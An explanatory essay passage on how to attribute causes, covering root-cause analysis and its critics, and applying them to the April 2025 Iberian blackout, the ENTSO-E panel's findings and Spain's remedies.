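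The post's example from climate policy shows the danger. It attributes practically all of the recent fall in carbon emissions from US power stations to natural gas replacing coal. A commenter found US government figures showing a 28% fall from 2005 to 2017, and calculated that switching between fossil fuels accounted for only about half of it. The author conceded a couple of points but replied that gas was still the largest factor. The total saving and each cause's share of it also depend on how fast emissions would otherwise have grown.

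Gas emits about half as much carbon as coal for the same energy, so switching every coal plant to gas could at most halve the emissions from coal. Switching from coal to gas was the main cause of past reductions, but it can't be the main cause of reaching zero.

Measurement can settle arguments about which cause matters most only when the outcome divides into parts, as a program's running time does. The 80/20 rule doesn't apply when an outcome needs several conditions together, such as a lamp that lights only when all its switches are closed, because the conditions have no separate shares to rank.

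### The search for a root cause

After a serious failure, many engineers, hospitals and airlines use root-cause analysis, a family of methods for working back from the failure to something worth fixing. Taiichi Ohno, who developed Toyota's production system, taught workers to ask "why?" five times. In his example, a machine stops because a fuse blew. The fuse blew because a bearing was short of oil, and the bearing was short of oil because a pump was working badly. The pump had a worn shaft, and the shaft wore out because nobody had fitted a strainer to keep metal scraps out. Replacing the fuse would restart the machine until the next overload, but fitting a strainer should prevent another overload.

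In a 2004 guide for beginners, James Rooney and Lee Vanden Heuvel defined root causes as specific underlying causes that investigators can reasonably identify, that managers can control and that have effective remedies. Under this definition a root cause is a good place to intervene and a failure can have several, so root cause analysis is easier to defend than a search for a single fundamental cause.

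The anaesthetist Richard Cook rejected the idea of naming a single cause in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). Hospitals, power grids and airlines have layers of defence against single failures, so a catastrophe needs several small failures at once. Each is necessary, but only the combination is sufficient. Cook thought that people who single out one of them are meeting a social need for something to blame. He would often be right, because engineers remove the faults that can cause a disaster alone, which leaves the combinations. European grid operators, for example, have to run their networks so that they survive the loss of any single major line or generator.

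Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects that investigators have no principled place to stop tracing causes back. Ohno could have asked why nobody fitted the strainer and traced the failure to the purchasing department. Leveson also points out that accidents can happen when every component works as designed. Investigators concluded that the Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its legs jolted as they unfolded, and the software registered the jolt as a landing and shut off the engines. She wants investigators to ask why the system's controls failed to keep it within safe limits, instead of which part broke.

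Sidney Dekker, who studies accidents and human error, argues that investigators construct causes more than they find them. He describes systems that drift into failure through decisions that each seemed reasonable. Alaska Airlines, for example, lengthened the interval between greasings of a large screw in the tail of its aircraft several times, with approval. In 2000 the screw's threads gave way on one plane and 88 people died.

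How much these objections matter depends on how the combinations overlap. Suppose a system has ten hidden weaknesses and any three together cause an accident, which makes 120 dangerous combinations. After an accident, investigators blame one weakness and managers fix it. The fix would have prevented that accident, but 84 of the 120 combinations remain, so Cook's pessimism is justified. If instead one weakness belonged to every dangerous combination, fixing it would prevent every accident, and it would be reasonable to call it the root cause. We have to measure to learn which kind of system we have, as we did with the slow program.

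### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on a mild, sunny day, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, who published their final report in March 2026.

The Iberian blackout began with too much voltage. Grid operators control voltage partly through reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby. Heavily loaded power lines also absorb it, so voltage tends to rise when the lines carry less power. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describe the sequence.

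| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Voltage and power oscillate across Iberia. Investigators later trace this to the controls of a plant in southern Spain. |
| 12:19–12:22 | A slower, well-known oscillation sets in between Iberia and eastern Europe. |
| 12:03–12:32 | Operators reconnect lines and cut exports. The oscillations die down, but the lines carry less power and voltage rises. |
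| 12:32:00 onwards | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW, and some small ones disconnect. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada shuts down, disconnecting 355 MW. |
| 12:33:16–12:33:18 | Another 1,655 MW disconnects in south-western and central Spain. |
| 12:33:19–12:33:24 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe, their links to it break and the grid collapses. |

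Each plant that shut down had been absorbing reactive power, so its shutdown raised the voltage further and pushed other plants towards shutting down. The panel could not establish why some of the early shutdowns happened.

Several weaknesses made this possible, and the panel recommended remedies for them.

| Weakness | Recommended remedy |
|---|---|
| Renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. | Make generators respond to voltage wherever possible. |
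| Several conventional plants met the requirement for reactive power less than 75% of the time, and paid no penalty. | Check reserves in real time, and have regulators enforce the rules. |
| Operators switched reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, by hand, and only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. | Switch them automatically. |
| Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main grid, the level at which some plants could disconnect. | Keep to the European range of 380 to 420. |
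| Some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed. | Check their protection settings. |
| The grid did not damp oscillations well enough. | Monitor and damp them better across Europe. |

The panel's media briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), says there was "not a single root cause", though its diagram of how the factors combined is titled a "root cause tree". ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, called the blackout a "perfect storm of multiple factors" (Euronews, 2026). But the panel did not treat every factor alike. Its final report calls ineffective voltage control in Spain "the key phenomenon", according to the UK Energy Research Centre's commentary *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

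The two statements are compatible because "ineffective voltage control" is a coarse variable that covers most of the weaknesses in the table. The panel also had evidence for singling it out, because its simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The simulations also showed that more inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in speed, would not have kept Iberia in step with Europe. This is strong evidence against some commentators' claim that a lack of inertia was to blame.

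Voltage control is also a relatively stable cause, since improving it should help against many triggers, not only the faulty controls at the plant in southern Spain. If those controls had worked properly, there might have been no blackout that day. But a different disturbance could have raised the voltage on another day, and a grid with weak voltage control would have been vulnerable to that too.

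Reactive power doesn't travel far, so the description should say where voltage control was lacking. Few of the conventional plants that could adjust the voltage were in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar plants were. Extra reserves in the north might have done little. "Too little voltage control in the south-west" is therefore a better description than "Spain had too little voltage control", which, a bit like "total cholesterol was too high", combines things that have different effects.

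Cook's account fits the event well. Power Magazine reports that none of the weaknesses would have caused a collapse alone. Leveson's account also fits, because some of the harm came from measures that worked as designed. The operators damped the oscillations, but this raised the voltage. The automatic system that disconnects customers when power runs short also worked, but Bialek explains that it made the excess voltage worse, though blocking it would not have saved the grid. His diagnosis resembles Dekker's drift. He calls the interaction between oscillations and voltage the direct cause, and says the underlying cause was that Spain added renewable plants for years while paying less attention to adapting how it ran the grid.

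A defender of root-cause analysis can also claim the investigation as a success, because it found specific weaknesses that the responsible organisations could control and proposed a remedy for each. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports 23 recommendations, 13 of them tied directly to the root causes. Cook's objection applies to a report that names one root cause and stops there, whereas this one named more than one and recommended changes.

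Spain's remedies so far have focused on voltage control. The operator, Red Eléctrica, at first ran more gas plants to keep the grid stable, which is expensive. In March 2026 it also began to let renewable plants adjust their reactive power on instruction, and by the end of October it had cleared 15 of a possible 32.5 gigawatts to do so (Acosta, 2026, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables*). Both measures act on the same coarse cause, so identifying a cause correctly can still leave a choice of remedies.

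The panel declined to assign blame. Red Eléctrica (2025) pointed to generators that had not provided the voltage control the rules required. Spain's competition regulator opened cases against Red Eléctrica and the large power companies in April 2026. By early December it had set the first fines, for minor breaches, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). "Ineffective voltage control" is too broad to show who was to blame, because it covers the conduct of the operator, the generators and the people who wrote the rules.

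### Saying what the named cause answers to

People can name one cause without misleading anyone if they also say four things:

- Outcome: what exactly does the cause explain?
- Contrast: what might have happened instead?
- Baseline: which real or imagined case are we comparing with?
- Intervention: what change to the cause would have made the difference?

The same blackout gives different answers when these entries change.

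| Outcome | Contrast | Baseline | Named cause | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cascade started in Spain | It started in Portugal | Portugal at the same moment | Renewable plants that didn't respond to voltage, and a higher voltage limit | Change both rules |
| Plants shut down below 435 kilovolts | They stayed connected | The same plants with correct settings | Protection settings that were too low | Reset them |
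| Iberia lost power at 12:33 | It kept its power | The same minute with more reactive power available in the south-west | Too little voltage control there | Add reserves that respond quickly |

The first row lists two causes because Spain and Portugal differed in two relevant ways, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Only a simulation that changed one rule at a time could show whether either would have been enough on its own.

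The rule also clarifies the political argument over whether renewable energy caused the blackout. Someone who says it did may be comparing Spain's grid with one run mostly on gas and nuclear power, and the intervention would be to build fewer solar farms. PV Tech reports Cortinas's view that the problem was voltage control, not renewables. He is comparing Spain's grid with one that has the same solar farms but better voltage control, which Portugal's renewable plants were already helping to provide. The two sides could agree on every event in those ninety seconds and still recommend different things, so they need to argue about which intervention is cheaper, safer and more likely to work.
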